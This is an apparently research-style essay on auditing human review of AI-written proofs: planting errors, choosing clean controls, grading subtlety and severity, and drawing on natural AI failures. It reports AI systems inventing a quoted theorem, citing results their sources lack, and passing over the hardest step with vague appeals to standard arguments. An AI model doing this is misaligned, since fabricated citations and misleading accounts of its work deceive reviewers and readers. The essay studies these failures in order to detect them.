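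In the manuscript, W means winning a game and W with a bar on top means losing it, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. In the extracted version, the proof adds a game whenever the average chance of winning, not losing, is above δ, and the next step no longer follows. Sienicki and Sienicki had a counterexample with two games that the players always win or lose together, a 95% chance of winning, and δ set to 10%. Under the garbled rule, the proof continues because 95% is more than 10%, but neither game has a chance of loss above 10%. The counterexample is valid, but it refutes the garbled formula rather than OpenAI's. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page again. They also proved the lemma independently and found no confirmed error in the selected later steps they checked.

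An auditor would have counted that objection against the reviewers as a false alarm, even though their reasoning was sound. The opposite problem is worse. If the auditor had planted an error by deleting the bar, the altered proof and the clean control would have had identical extracted text, and no reviewer working from that text could have told them apart.

Reviewers must receive the typeset document, not extracted text. The auditor should produce the altered and clean versions from the same source files, then compare the typeset pages by eye. Some reviewers will still copy passages into other software, so the instructions should ask them to check every objection against the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend saving an image of the page for every alleged error. These images would also help the auditor settle disputes.

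### Length, field and novelty

The length of the proofs depends mostly on how many hours of reading the auditor can pay for. Proofs of 5 to 20 pages are a reasonable choice for most of the audit, with a few longer ones to see whether the detection rate drops with length. A short lemma cut from a long paper can't replace a long proof, because cutting it out removes the distant definitions and conditions that make errors in long proofs hard to see.

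Requiring Lean proofs skews the choice of field. Number theory and combinatorics account for more than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, partly because Mathlib doesn't yet cover some other areas well. An audit limited to host proofs with Lean versions could end up measuring how well number theorists and combinatorialists check proofs, and it would leave out the proofs that most depend on human readers. The auditor should therefore include some host proofs without Lean versions and spend the extra money needed to check them.

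Each host proof should go to at least one specialist in its exact topic and one mathematician from a neighboring area. The study should record which reviewer is which, because nobody knows how much specialist knowledge helps. The closest specialists are also the most likely to have seen the original.

If an AI proof has already been published, a reviewer who finds the original online can compare the two files and locate the planted error in minutes, without understanding any of the mathematics. The best protection is to use unreleased proofs, obtained by arrangement with an AI company or by running a model on new problems. Unreleased proofs need more checking, because no outside expert has had a chance to find their errors.

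If the auditor has to use a public proof, rewriting it helps keep reviewers from recognizing it or finding the original. Gui and colleagues had two AI models rephrase short proofs, compared 100 of the results with the originals by hand, and found no changes in mathematical content. A 20-page proof has many more places where rewriting could introduce an error, so the auditor should rewrite both the clean controls and the altered proofs before checking them for correctness. Even after rewriting, a search for the theorem may find the original. Reviewers need to look up cited papers, so banning internet use would be unrealistic. The auditor can ask them not to search for the proof they are reviewing, ask afterwards whether they recognized it, and set aside the reviews of those who did.

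### How many clean controls to keep

Using altered proofs in half of the reviews and clean proofs in the other half is a sensible starting point. Suppose 20 reviewers each receive four of 20 host proofs, two altered and two clean, for a total of 80 reviews. The auditor can arrange for two reviewers to see each host altered and two others to see it clean, so that no reviewer sees both forms. Each host then serves as its own control, so an unusually confusing one can't distort the comparison. If both reviewers of a clean version object to the same line, the auditor has strong reason to suspect a natural error.

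Forty clean reviews are enough for a rough estimate of how often reviewers raise false alarms. If none of the 40 contained a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). With only 10 clean reviews, it could be as high as 26%. Both figures assume that the reviews are independent, which is optimistic when two people read the same proof. An audit in which errors are rarer needs a larger share of clean controls. Two or three spare host proofs are also useful in case one turns out to be wrong.

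### A checklist for host proofs

Accept a proof as a host if:

1. An AI system wrote the text, apart from small repairs, and the auditor has saved a dated copy. (OpenAI updated its ten proofs five days after releasing them.)
2. At least two specialists who will not be reviewers have checked every step, including the steps that the text skips.
3. A reference solution or a Lean proof confirms the theorem, or further specialists have checked the text.
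4. For any Lean proof, the code uses only the standard axioms and passes a second checker, and an expert has compared the formal statement with the published theorem.
5. Somebody has compared the Lean proof with the text and resolved every difference.
6. The typeset pages show every symbol correctly.
7. Suitable reviewers are available who have not seen the proof and can finish it in the hours the auditor can pay for.

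Reject it if:

1. The only evidence for the text is that a Lean proof of the theorem exists.
2. The specialists still disagree about whether some step is justified.
3. There is no readable proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis.
4. A quick search for the theorem or a distinctive phrase finds the original, and rewriting doesn't help.

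## Writing the errors and grading their difficulty

Once a host proof has passed these checks, the auditor has to add an error to it. This is hard because many changes to a correct proof leave it correct, and a reader can notice many others without following the mathematics.

A textbook proof shows the difficulties well. It is much simpler than anything an auditor would use, but it fits on half a page.

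### A proof to damage

A function f is continuous at a point x if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ(x) > 0 such that f(y) differs from f(x) by less than ε whenever y is within δ(x) of x. This distance can depend on x. If, for each ε, a single distance works for all points, f is uniformly continuous.

The theorem is that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is uniformly continuous. It would be false without the endpoint 0. The function 1/x gets steeper and steeper near 0, so the distance that works at each point shrinks toward zero, and no single distance works everywhere.

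The usual proof has four steps:

1. Fix ε > 0. For each point x, choose δ(x) > 0 such that f(y) is within ε/2 of f(x) for every y within δ(x) of x.
2. Around each x, take the open interval that reaches δ(x)/2 to either side. These small intervals cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Because that interval is closed and bounded, finitely many of them already cover it. (This property is called compactness.)
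3. Let δ be half the smallest δ(c), where c runs over the centers of those finitely many intervals. The smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so δ > 0.
4. Take any y and z less than δ apart. Some center c is within δ(c)/2 of y. The distance from z to c is then less than δ + δ(c)/2, which is at most δ(c). So f(y) and f(z) are both within ε/2 of f(c), and differ from each other by less than ε.

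### Inserting the error

1. Choose a step that the conclusion depends on. Step 2 is a good target, because it is the only place where the proof uses the fact that the interval is closed.
2. Change it to something that a competent author might have written. Here the auditor removes the finite cover and defines δ as the infimum of all the δ(x), which is the largest number that none of them falls below. The new text adds that δ is positive because every δ(x) is.
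3. Make the dependent edits. The small intervals no longer have a purpose, so they go too. Step 4 shrinks to a line: if y and z are less than δ apart, they are less than δ(y) apart, so f(z) is within ε/2 of f(y).
4. Confirm that the new step is false or unjustified. The infimum of infinitely many positive numbers can be 0, as it is for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The altered argument would also prove that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the interval without 0, which is false.
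5. Record where the error is, and write a model diagnosis, which is the explanation that a good report would contain. In this case, it is that δ might be 0.
6. Have a second expert check the result. They should look for the error before seeing the diagnosis, then compare their objection with it.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI judge checks the reasoning in solutions to competition and exam problems. In one type of altered copy, a single number is wrong but the final answer stays correct. The error is placed at random between 40% and 70% of the way through, so that the judge can't find it by inspecting only the first or last step. An auditor should also usually avoid the opening and closing lines, but should spread the errors more widely than this, since mathematicians who review several proofs might notice that the errors are always in the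 middle.

Changing a number at random is also riskier in a research proof. Many constants there are larger than they need to be, so replacing a 4 with a 5 may leave the proof correct.

Dependent edits matter because a contradiction between two lines lets a reader catch the error by proofreading. If the auditor had left the small intervals in the altered proof, an alert reader would have wondered why they were there. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 713 machine learning papers with one error each. The AI models that wrote the errors could alter several passages to keep each paper coherent. The set also records passages that the error undermined but that were left unchanged. In one paper about reviewers who collude, the model altered a formula so that a reviewer's bid for a paper added 0.1 to a matching score instead of doubling it. The set lists five other passages in that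 paper, all reporting how well the collusion worked, that the new formula no longer supports. An error in a definition likewise undermines other parts of a proof, so the auditor should list every place where a reviewer could reasonably object.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. An AI model proposed a single edit, and software accepted it only if the original text occurred exactly once, the replacement differed from it, the citation keys stayed the same, and the paper still compiled. These checks are sensible, but they don't establish that the new text is wrong or that a reader could tell. One edit reduced the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269. The stated conflict is with the abstract's total of about 290,000, but a difference of 10 can't contradict a total rounded that heavily. Unless the paper also prints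 an exact figure somewhere, no reviewer could have found this error.

The second expert is there to catch such cases. Xi and colleagues had pairs of researchers check 58 of their errors, and both members of the pair judged 57 of them valid. The other could not be identified from the paper alone. This is encouraging for errors written by AI, though the checkers were shown the errors and the papers were not proofs. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers without checking every one by hand, and admitted to some unease about it. An audit of mathematicians needs to check every error, because it will have perhaps 20, and any invalid one would count unfairly against reviewers who missed it.

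### Kinds of error

Reviewers may be good at noticing one kind of error and bad at another, so an audit needs several kinds. The table gives an example of each main type.

| Type | Example in the altered proof | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False inference | The terms of the series tend to 0, so the series converges. | The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to 0, but the sum grows without limit. |
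| Dropped hypothesis | Nested, nonempty closed sets of real numbers have a point in common. | The sets must also be bounded. The sets of numbers that are at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on have no common point. |
| Exchanged quantifiers | For every x there is a suitable δ, so some δ suits every x. | The right δ may depend on x. |
| Misapplied theorem | The functions xⁿ are continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 and converge at each point, so their limit is continuous. | The theorem requires uniform convergence. This limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the endpoint. |
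| Missing case | An argument about all primes treats those that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. | It omits the prime 2. |
| Wrong constant | x and z are both within 1/10 of y, so they are within 1/10 of each other. | They may be almost 1/5 apart. |
| False citation | An earlier paper proves the bound for every n. | That paper proves it only for sufficiently large n. |
| Omitted key argument | The process stops after finitely many steps. | The auditor has deleted the proof that it stops. |

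The types overlap. The infimum error is a false inference, but it also amounts to exchanging quantifiers, since it treats a distance that may differ from point to point as if it were the same for all points. The labels help an auditor vary the errors, so it doesn't matter much if two people label the same error differently.

Some published lists classify mistakes that AI systems made in proofs. *ComBench* (2026), which covers olympiad combinatorics, includes faulty induction, such as deleting an object and assuming the rest still satisfies the hypothesis. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes checking a claim for n = 1, 3 and 5 and declaring it true for all positive integers. Both would be useful to add to the table, although a research mathematician would probably spot the second at once.

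Omissions are the most awkward type of error, but Litvak found them valuable. The first errors planted in the psychology papers were so basic that AI models caught them immediately, and the test became harder only when Litvak began deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The final set of 100 errors included both altered claims and omissions, and the best single system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

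This result is weaker than it seems, because an omission may not make a paper wrong. In one of the seven cases, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Litvak thought a careful reviewer would certainly ask about these. That may be right, but many published papers lack such statements, and a reviewer who doesn't ask about them may have lower expectations.

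Omissions from a proof create the same problem, because mathematicians disagree about which gaps count as errors. A planted omission should therefore remove an argument that an expert could not supply in a few lines, and the second expert should confirm this by trying. It is often better to replace the deleted argument with a short, false one. The auditor can still include a few pure omissions, but should report the detection rate for them separately.

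Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, relied more on logical gaps. The human-written part of their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions with planted errors, all to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gaps make up 27 of the 77 entries in their count of error types, compared with 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation slips. They explain that gaps were easier to control. Their choice suits a competition, where a marking scheme lists what a solution has to justify, but research proofs have no such list.

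### Subtlety and severity

An analyst would probably notice the infimum error quickly. Compactness is the main idea of the proof, so an analyst who reaches the end without seeing it used will go back to look for it. The error is therefore severe but, at least for an analyst, not subtle.

Deleting one word can produce the opposite kind of error. Suppose the auditor restores the original proof and then deletes "half" from step 3, so that δ is the smallest δ(c) rather than half of it. The dependent edit shortens step 4, leaving only the claim that z is within δ(c) of c. That claim no longer follows. If c is 0.5 and δ(c) is 0.2, then y could be 0.59 and z could be 0.78. These are less than 0.2 apart, and y is within 0.1 of c, but z is 0.28 away from c. The error is hard to see because most readers have seen many similar proofs and assume the constants are correct. Anyone who sees it can repair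 it by putting "half" back.

This error also shows why the model diagnosis needs care. The theorem's conclusion still holds with the larger δ, and only the stated reason is false. If c is the center of a small interval that contains the midpoint of y and z, instead of one that contains y, then y and z are both within δ(c) of c and the rest of the argument goes through. It would be natural, but wrong, to write in the diagnosis that δ is now too large. An auditor relying on that diagnosis might penalize a reviewer who correctly saw that the larger δ works.

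*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, usefully divides errors by severity into fatal and recoverable. A fatal error invalidates the argument or prevents it from reaching its conclusion, while a recoverable one needs only a minor correction or additional justification and leaves the main strategy unchanged. The missing "half" is clearly recoverable. The infimum error is fatal because the altered text has lost its central idea, the finite cover. Any analyst could restore that idea from memory, but this would not be possible with a new theorem.

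The auditor can also make a severe error more subtle. Suppose the auditor alters the proof so that each δ(x) is as large as possible, up to a maximum of 1. The auditor then writes that δ(x) varies continuously with x because f is continuous, so δ(x) has a smallest value on a closed interval, and this value must be positive. A reader who looks for where the proof uses the closed interval will now find such a step, and a continuous function on a closed interval does have a smallest value.

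However, the claim that δ(x) varies continuously is false. One counterexample is the function f that rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, falls linearly to 0.5 at x = 0.6, then climbs linearly to 2 at x = 1. With ε = 2, f may change by anything less than 1. The peak at x = 0.5 is exactly 1 higher than f(0), so δ(0) is 0.5. From a starting point slightly to the right of 0, the peak is less than 1 higher, so the allowed distance jumps to about 0.73.

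The severity of this version is debatable, because the δ(x) do have a positive smallest value but proving it takes a new argument of several lines. Experts might disagree about whether the proof needs additional justification or has failed. The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* flagged such cases for discussion, and an auditor should settle them with the second expert before sending the proof out.

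Separate grades for subtlety and severity are therefore better than a single grade for difficulty, because both affect how much a missed error matters. It is alarming when a reviewer misses an obvious fatal error, but hardly a failure of review to miss a subtle slip that one line would repair. Most of the planted errors should be fatal, since these are the most important for reviewers to catch and the ones they have the least reason to leave out of a report. Their subtlety should vary as widely as possible, because the test can't distinguish between reviewers if they all catch everything or all catch nothing.

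### How recent benchmarks grade errors

The four benchmarks with planted errors (Zubeldia, Ospanov, Xi and Litvak) all tested AI reviewers, so their detection rates don't predict how mathematicians would do. Building them also meant deciding how hard each error is, as a test of mathematicians would.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They wrote each error to fit one of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues) and one of three levels of difficulty (subtle, clear or blatant). In mathematics, a subtle error could be a flipped sign on a less important term, a clear one could be a deleted term or a product in place of a sum, and a blatant one could be an equation whose units don't match.

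They call these levels severity, but the labels describe how visible an error is, and the scale mixes severity with visibility. Among the general issues, the lowest level includes typing errors such as "affect" for "effect", which do no damage but are easy to see. The highest level includes a contradiction between the abstract and the body of the paper, which is both damaging and easy to see.

Ospanov and colleagues graded an error's severity by the number of points it would lose. They started from a correct solution, matched its parts to the marking scheme, picked a target grade from 0 to 7 at random, and inserted errors to bring the solution down to that grade. Errors in fundamental parts of a proof lose more points because later parts depend on them. Even with a marking scheme, two human graders gave the same grade only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85%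 of the time. A fine scale of severity is unlikely to be reliable for research proofs, which have no marking scheme, so two or three levels are probably enough.

An auditor can still start by choosing what the error should undermine, as Xi and colleagues did. They had an AI model list a paper's main claims and then write an error to undermine one of them. For a proof, the auditor could list the lemmas and main steps, note which ones support the theorem, and decide which should fail before writing the error. The severity then follows from the proof's structure and depends less on somebody's impression of the finished error.

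Xi and colleagues generated thousands of errors and discarded the easy ones instead of assigning levels of subtlety. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy, or if a fresh copy of that model then found it in the altered paper. This left 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 7% of those by GPT 5. The remaining errors were difficult for AI reviewers, the best of which found 39% of them when allowed to point to ten passages per paper.

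The same filter could help with proofs, but only as a rough screen. It selects errors that are hard for a particular AI model, and people have different weaknesses. A model can recompute every constant in a 20-page proof without getting tired, so it would probably find the missing "half", which a mathematician might miss. Filtering out everything that a model catches could remove the slips that are hardest for human reviewers.

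### Assigned and measured difficulty

It is hard for the person who writes an error to judge how subtle it is. They know where it is, so it tends to look obvious to them, or they are pleased with how well they have hidden it. From the results of Zubeldia and colleagues, we can compare the difficulty levels assigned in the study design with how often reviewers found the errors. The table gives the average detection rates of the AI reviewers, leaving out two that found almost nothing.

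| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The labels carry some information, since the reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row. The middle level is less convincing, because in three of the eight comparisons the reviewers found clear errors less often than subtle ones. For general issues, Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, which were labelled subtle but were easier to spot than the inconsistencies labelled clear. The reversal for mathematics in astrophysics papers could be chance, because each level had only 14 errors.

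Some of the individual labels also look doubtful, and many mathematicians would swap the labels on the following two errors. One "subtle" error starts a sum at n = 0 instead of n = 1, which makes the first term divide by zero because each term is divided by n². One "blatant" error replaces 1/(1 − v²) with 1/√(1 − v²) in a standard formula from relativity, and the result looks normal to anyone who doesn't check it.

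The levels are even less comparable between types of error. In astrophysics, the AI reviewers found 24% of the blatant citation errors but 47% of the subtle mathematical ones. Zubeldia and colleagues had warned that they designed the scale to be consistent only within each type. Levels for errors in proofs will have the same limitation, since a false citation can be blatant to someone who opens the cited paper but impossible for anyone else to spot.

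A pilot with mathematicians is the best remedy, but it can't measure each error's difficulty precisely. If three of four readers find an error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (at 95% confidence). Testing the scale as a whole takes fewer readings. Two errors at each of three levels of subtlety, with four readers per error, would take 24 readings, eight per level. If readers found the error in seven of the eight readings at the obvious level and one of the eight at the subtle level, the labels would be roughly right. If they found it in five at the obvious level and four at the subtle level, the labels would be close to useless, and the auditor should rewrite the errors or drop the scale.

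Pilot readers know too much to review the same theorem in the main audit, which is a problem in a field with only a few dozen experts. The second expert can partly replace them, so no one else has to be recruited. That person looks for the error before seeing the diagnosis, so the auditor can record whether they found it and how long it took. Someone who knows there is an error will find it faster than an ordinary reviewer, so the times are useful mainly for ranking the errors by difficulty.

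The auditor should finalize the difficulty grades before the main audit starts. If errors are relabeled as subtle because most reviewers missed them, any finding that reviewers do worse on subtle errors is true by definition. If the original labels turn out to be poor, the auditor should still report the detection rates under those labels and say that the labels were poor.

### One error per proof

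Planting several errors in each proof would produce more data from the same number of reviewers. Forty reviews of proofs with one error each give 40 chances to detect an error. If reviewers detected half of them, the 95% confidence range would run from 34% to 66%. With four errors per proof, there would be 160 chances and the range would narrow to between 42% and 58%, provided that finding one error didn't affect finding the others.

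That condition is unlikely to hold for mathematicians, who may stop at the first fatal error. Even the annotators for *AdvancedMathBench*, whose job was to mark errors, didn't have to record any after the first fatal one. If an auditor counted the later errors as misses, the most efficient reviewers would get some of the worst scores. A cluster of serious mistakes in an otherwise competent proof would also make reviewers suspect tampering.

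Several errors in one proof can also interfere with one another mathematically. If a lemma is false, a later step that relies on it may be wrong for two reasons or impossible to judge. The auditor would then need a diagnosis for each combination of errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each altered copy and tested whether a blatant error draws attention away from a subtle one. They found no clear sign that it does. The AI reviewers detected 47% of errors when the most visible of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. But because every copy contained four errors, the test couldn't show whether the presence of other errors affects detection at all. Copies with one error each would have settled this, but even for five papers they would have cost about as much as the entire astrophysics part of the study. The result also may not hold for mathematicians,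 since an AI reviewer told to examine a whole paper has little reason to stop early.

One error per proof is therefore the safer default. It gives less precise estimates, but each result has a clear meaning. An auditor who badly needs more data could put two recoverable errors in unrelated parts of a long proof and ask reviewers to continue to the end whatever they find. The auditor should group those proofs separately and compare their detection rate with the rate for similar errors planted alone.

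## Making the errors resemble those that AI systems make

An auditor could follow all of this advice and still plant errors that no AI system would make. After First Proof's first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that checking the answers almost made you say, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" If he is right, experts who invent errors from experience will tend to produce the kind that humans make. The auditor needs a collection of errors that AI systems have made on their own to copy from.

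### Natural errors in First Proof's second batch

The second batch, from June 2026, is probably the most useful public collection for research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems that contributors supplied from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several public AI models, which solved none of them.

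First Proof then ran the four AI systems itself. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls existing models many times and combines the results. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. One harness returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 submissions instead of 40.

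Two or three specialists refereed each submission, knowing the system only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then settled on one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
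- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to make the correction without review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. An auditor could use the editors' question to grade the severity of planted errors.

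Five submissions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and the board rejected 19. Seven of the 22 failures in the last two groups are not worth imitating. Five of the rejected submissions were presented as incomplete, and two others were attempts to prove something false, so they don't test whether a reviewer notices a flaw in a proof that looks finished.

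### Four proofs that looked finished

First Proof labels each submission with the problem number and a letter for the system. C is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and B is a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, that runs on the same model.

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes that do not enlarge areas. Submission 4C states a "Quoted Theorem", attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduces the answer from it almost at once. That paper contains no such theorem. ChatGPT had invented a statement essentially equivalent to the problem, which made the proof circular, and all three referees noticed.

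The error in 5C is much harder to see. The problem is whether a certain heat equation with random noise has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT found one such distribution and then had to rule out others. To do this, it cited a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere. It can fail on a set that has zero probability under the distribution already found, and a second distribution could be concentrated entirely on that set. The submission calls this the "key point". The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

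In problem 3, several weighted coins each land heads with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. Submission 3B relies on a comparison lemma that does not seem to be in the sources it cites, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma. ChatGPT's own answer, 3C, relies on a similar lemma that is also missing from its sources and is slightly stronger than an open conjecture. Two systems built on the same model can evidently make similar errors, so an auditor shouldn't count their failures as independent evidence of which errors are typical.

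Submission 8C, on a problem about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence), is mostly clear and readable. It spends a long time on easy material, then covers the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments and cites important works irrelevant to the claim. The editors' summary does not identify any one line as false.

Abouzaid and colleagues saw this pattern throughout the batch. The systems tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps. One solution to problem 9 even explains that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. That solution was correct, as were all four answers to problem 7, which also explained standard facts at length and left out some less standard arguments, so the pattern is not a reliable sign of an error. But it does show that a planted error belongs at the step that needed an idea, with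 the tedious calculations around it left intact.

Many of the errors that AI systems make on their own are gaps, which is a problem for an auditor, who has good reason to prefer planting false statements. The theorem invented in 4C is presumably true, since it amounts to the result Guth had proved. In 8A, another harness cited two papers for a "fact" that neither establishes in general. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether the submission deserved major revisions or rejection.

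Disagreements about rigor are less of a problem for citations, because mathematicians with different standards can still agree on whether a paper contains a theorem. The table lists possible ways to plant an error like each of the four.

| Natural error | How to plant a similar one | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Invented theorem (4C) | Delete the proof of a central lemma and attribute the lemma to a real paper that doesn't contain it. | The cited paper |
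| "Everywhere" for "almost everywhere" (5C) | Find a cited theorem that allows exceptions. Delete the part of the host proof that deals with them and restate the theorem without them. | The original wording of the theorem, and an example where the exceptions matter |
| False lemma credited to the literature (3B) | Strengthen a lemma until it is false, then replace its proof with a citation. | A counterexample |
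| Vague paragraph at the crucial step (8C) | Replace the hardest argument with an appeal to standard arguments and a few real but irrelevant references. | A second expert's failure to fill the gap in a few lines |

Referees found a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least 13 of the 39 submissions, so a set of 20 planted errors should probably include more than one false citation. But logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common type in *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs in which the question writers also classified the errors. Logical errors appeared in 40% of the answers by Claude Opus 4.6, and every other type stayed well below 20%. The two results may differ less than they seem to, since 3B would count as both a logical error and a false citation.

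*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) sorts the failures in First Proof's first batch into four patterns, including "citation fabrication" and "premise smuggling". Its own experiment covered only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof tested, so the categories are more useful than any frequencies.

The instructions given to a system may also affect its errors. ChatGPT's prompt asked for a proof or careful citation of every intermediate statement and added, "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". On problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem, while ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly used the same model, submitted some real progress and clearly stated that it had not proved the result. Nobody has tested whether the prompt caused this difference, but it easily could have. It is therefore safest to collect natural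 errors from the system that wrote the host proofs, running with the same instructions.

### Four sources of errors

**An expert writes the error.** This gives the auditor the most control, because the expert can choose the step, type and severity of the error and plant it in any host proof. The weakness, as Abouzaid's remark suggests, is that people write human mistakes. An expert who has spent a day reading failed AI proofs and their referee reports should do better than one who hasn't. The new text also has to read like the AI system's writing, which is harder for a paragraph than for a changed symbol.

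**A model writes the error on request.** This takes little effort, so an auditor can ask for a hundred errors and keep the best ten. The results depend heavily on the request. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) gave a model one line of a proof and asked for a single change that would leave the line incorrect but sensible. The changes included "closed interval" to "open interval", "irrational" to "rational" and an equals sign to a not-equals sign. Some of these might make decent errors, but a model that sees only one line can't tell which step is crucial or adjust the rest of the proof to match.

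More detailed prompts give more control over the errors a model writes. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI errors, asked models to add exactly one bug from a fixed list, avoid new comments or formatting changes, and report where they altered the code. It treats these bugs as a controlled baseline until enough natural ones are available. *RXSynth* (2026), a set of faulty Java programs, gave the model complete real examples, each in a buggy and a corrected version, before asking it to write new ones. An auditor could likewise show a model several of First Proof's failures together with the referees' diagnoses. *RXSynth* also warns that a generated bug can be genuine and still be a poor example if the set it belongs to doesn't resemble the real population of bugs.

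**The auditor restores an error from the model's earlier draft.** AI systems often write several drafts before they produce a correct proof, so the auditor can look for a mistake that the system later corrected. For example, ChatGPT's draft for Erdős Problem 650 contained a faulty rule. If the auditor had an AI-written version of the repaired proof, they could put that rule back. The planted error would then have the type, place and wording of one that an AI system made in that argument, and the correct version could serve as the clean control.

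The main obstacle is getting the drafts, which companies rarely publish, although First Proof has released the logs of the systems it tested, including those for its *Third Batch* (2026). A later draft may also have changed the notation or the order of the lemmas, so the old mistake might need editing to fit. And the system corrected the mistake, which suggests it was one of the easier ones to find.

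**The auditor uses a whole failed AI proof.** The error is natural by definition because nobody inserted it. Many such proofs are available below research level. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI proofs of problems at upper-undergraduate to early graduate level and marked where the errors were.

The drawback is that the auditor can't choose the error's type or place, and the proof may contain several errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) merged duplicate complaints from the second-batch referees and counted 24 distinct errors in 13 flawed proofs, nearly two each. There is also no correct version of the proof to use as a control. The auditor could make one by repairing the proof, but a referee estimated that fixing ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 would take an expert two days to perhaps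 a week. The repaired passages would also be in a person's words.

Even a natural error needs checking before it goes into an audit. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected faulty hardware designs written by AI models and by people, and confirmed by simulation that each one failed its test. Six of the 120 turned out to work exactly like the correct design and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that AI reviewers had apparently missed. A referee's mistaken objection could similarly distort an audit of proofs, so the second expert should confirm natural errors as carefully as planted ones.

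For most audits, the best mixture probably consists mainly of errors that experts have modeled on natural ones, with restored drafts wherever logs exist and a few whole failed proofs. The auditor should score the failed proofs separately, because they lack clean controls and often contain more than one error.

### How requested errors differ from real ones

One way to get realistic errors is to ask a model for them. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to write programs with the kind of logical error that a beginner would make. They then mixed 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 faulty programs by real students. Two annotators who did not know the source of each program took 164 of the 196 AI-written programs (84%) for student work.

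This result is less impressive without a matching figure for the real students, which the study doesn't report. The annotators correctly attributed 32 of the AI-written programs, about 16%, to AI. If they also attributed about 16% of the student programs to AI, they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. If they never made that mistake, about one in six of the AI-written programs had something recognizably artificial about it. An audit needs both figures to distinguish these cases.

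The mixture of errors was also too narrow. Faulty conditions and mishandled boundary cases made up 68% of the AI-written errors but only 37% of the students' errors. A residual category, which included wrong overall approaches and programs with several faults, made up 7% of the AI-written errors and 28% of the students' errors. Yet the annotators rated the AI-written errors as more plausible, at an average of 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78 for the real ones. Keramati and colleagues explain that the scale favored errors that showed one clear misconception, while real students' errors are messier. The prompts required exactly one error per program, which excluded much of that messiness. An audit with one planted error per proof has the same limitation.

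In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried instead to teach small language models to notice their own mistakes. They inspected the errors these models made when multiplying four-digit numbers and wrote a program to produce similar ones, such as a missed carry. They did the same for small Sudoku puzzles. They then trained models on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained these synthetic errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

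The trained models recognized synthetic errors well but usually did much worse on natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the synthetic errors and 20% of the natural ones. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 94% to 8% on Sudoku but only from 100% to 78% on multiplication.

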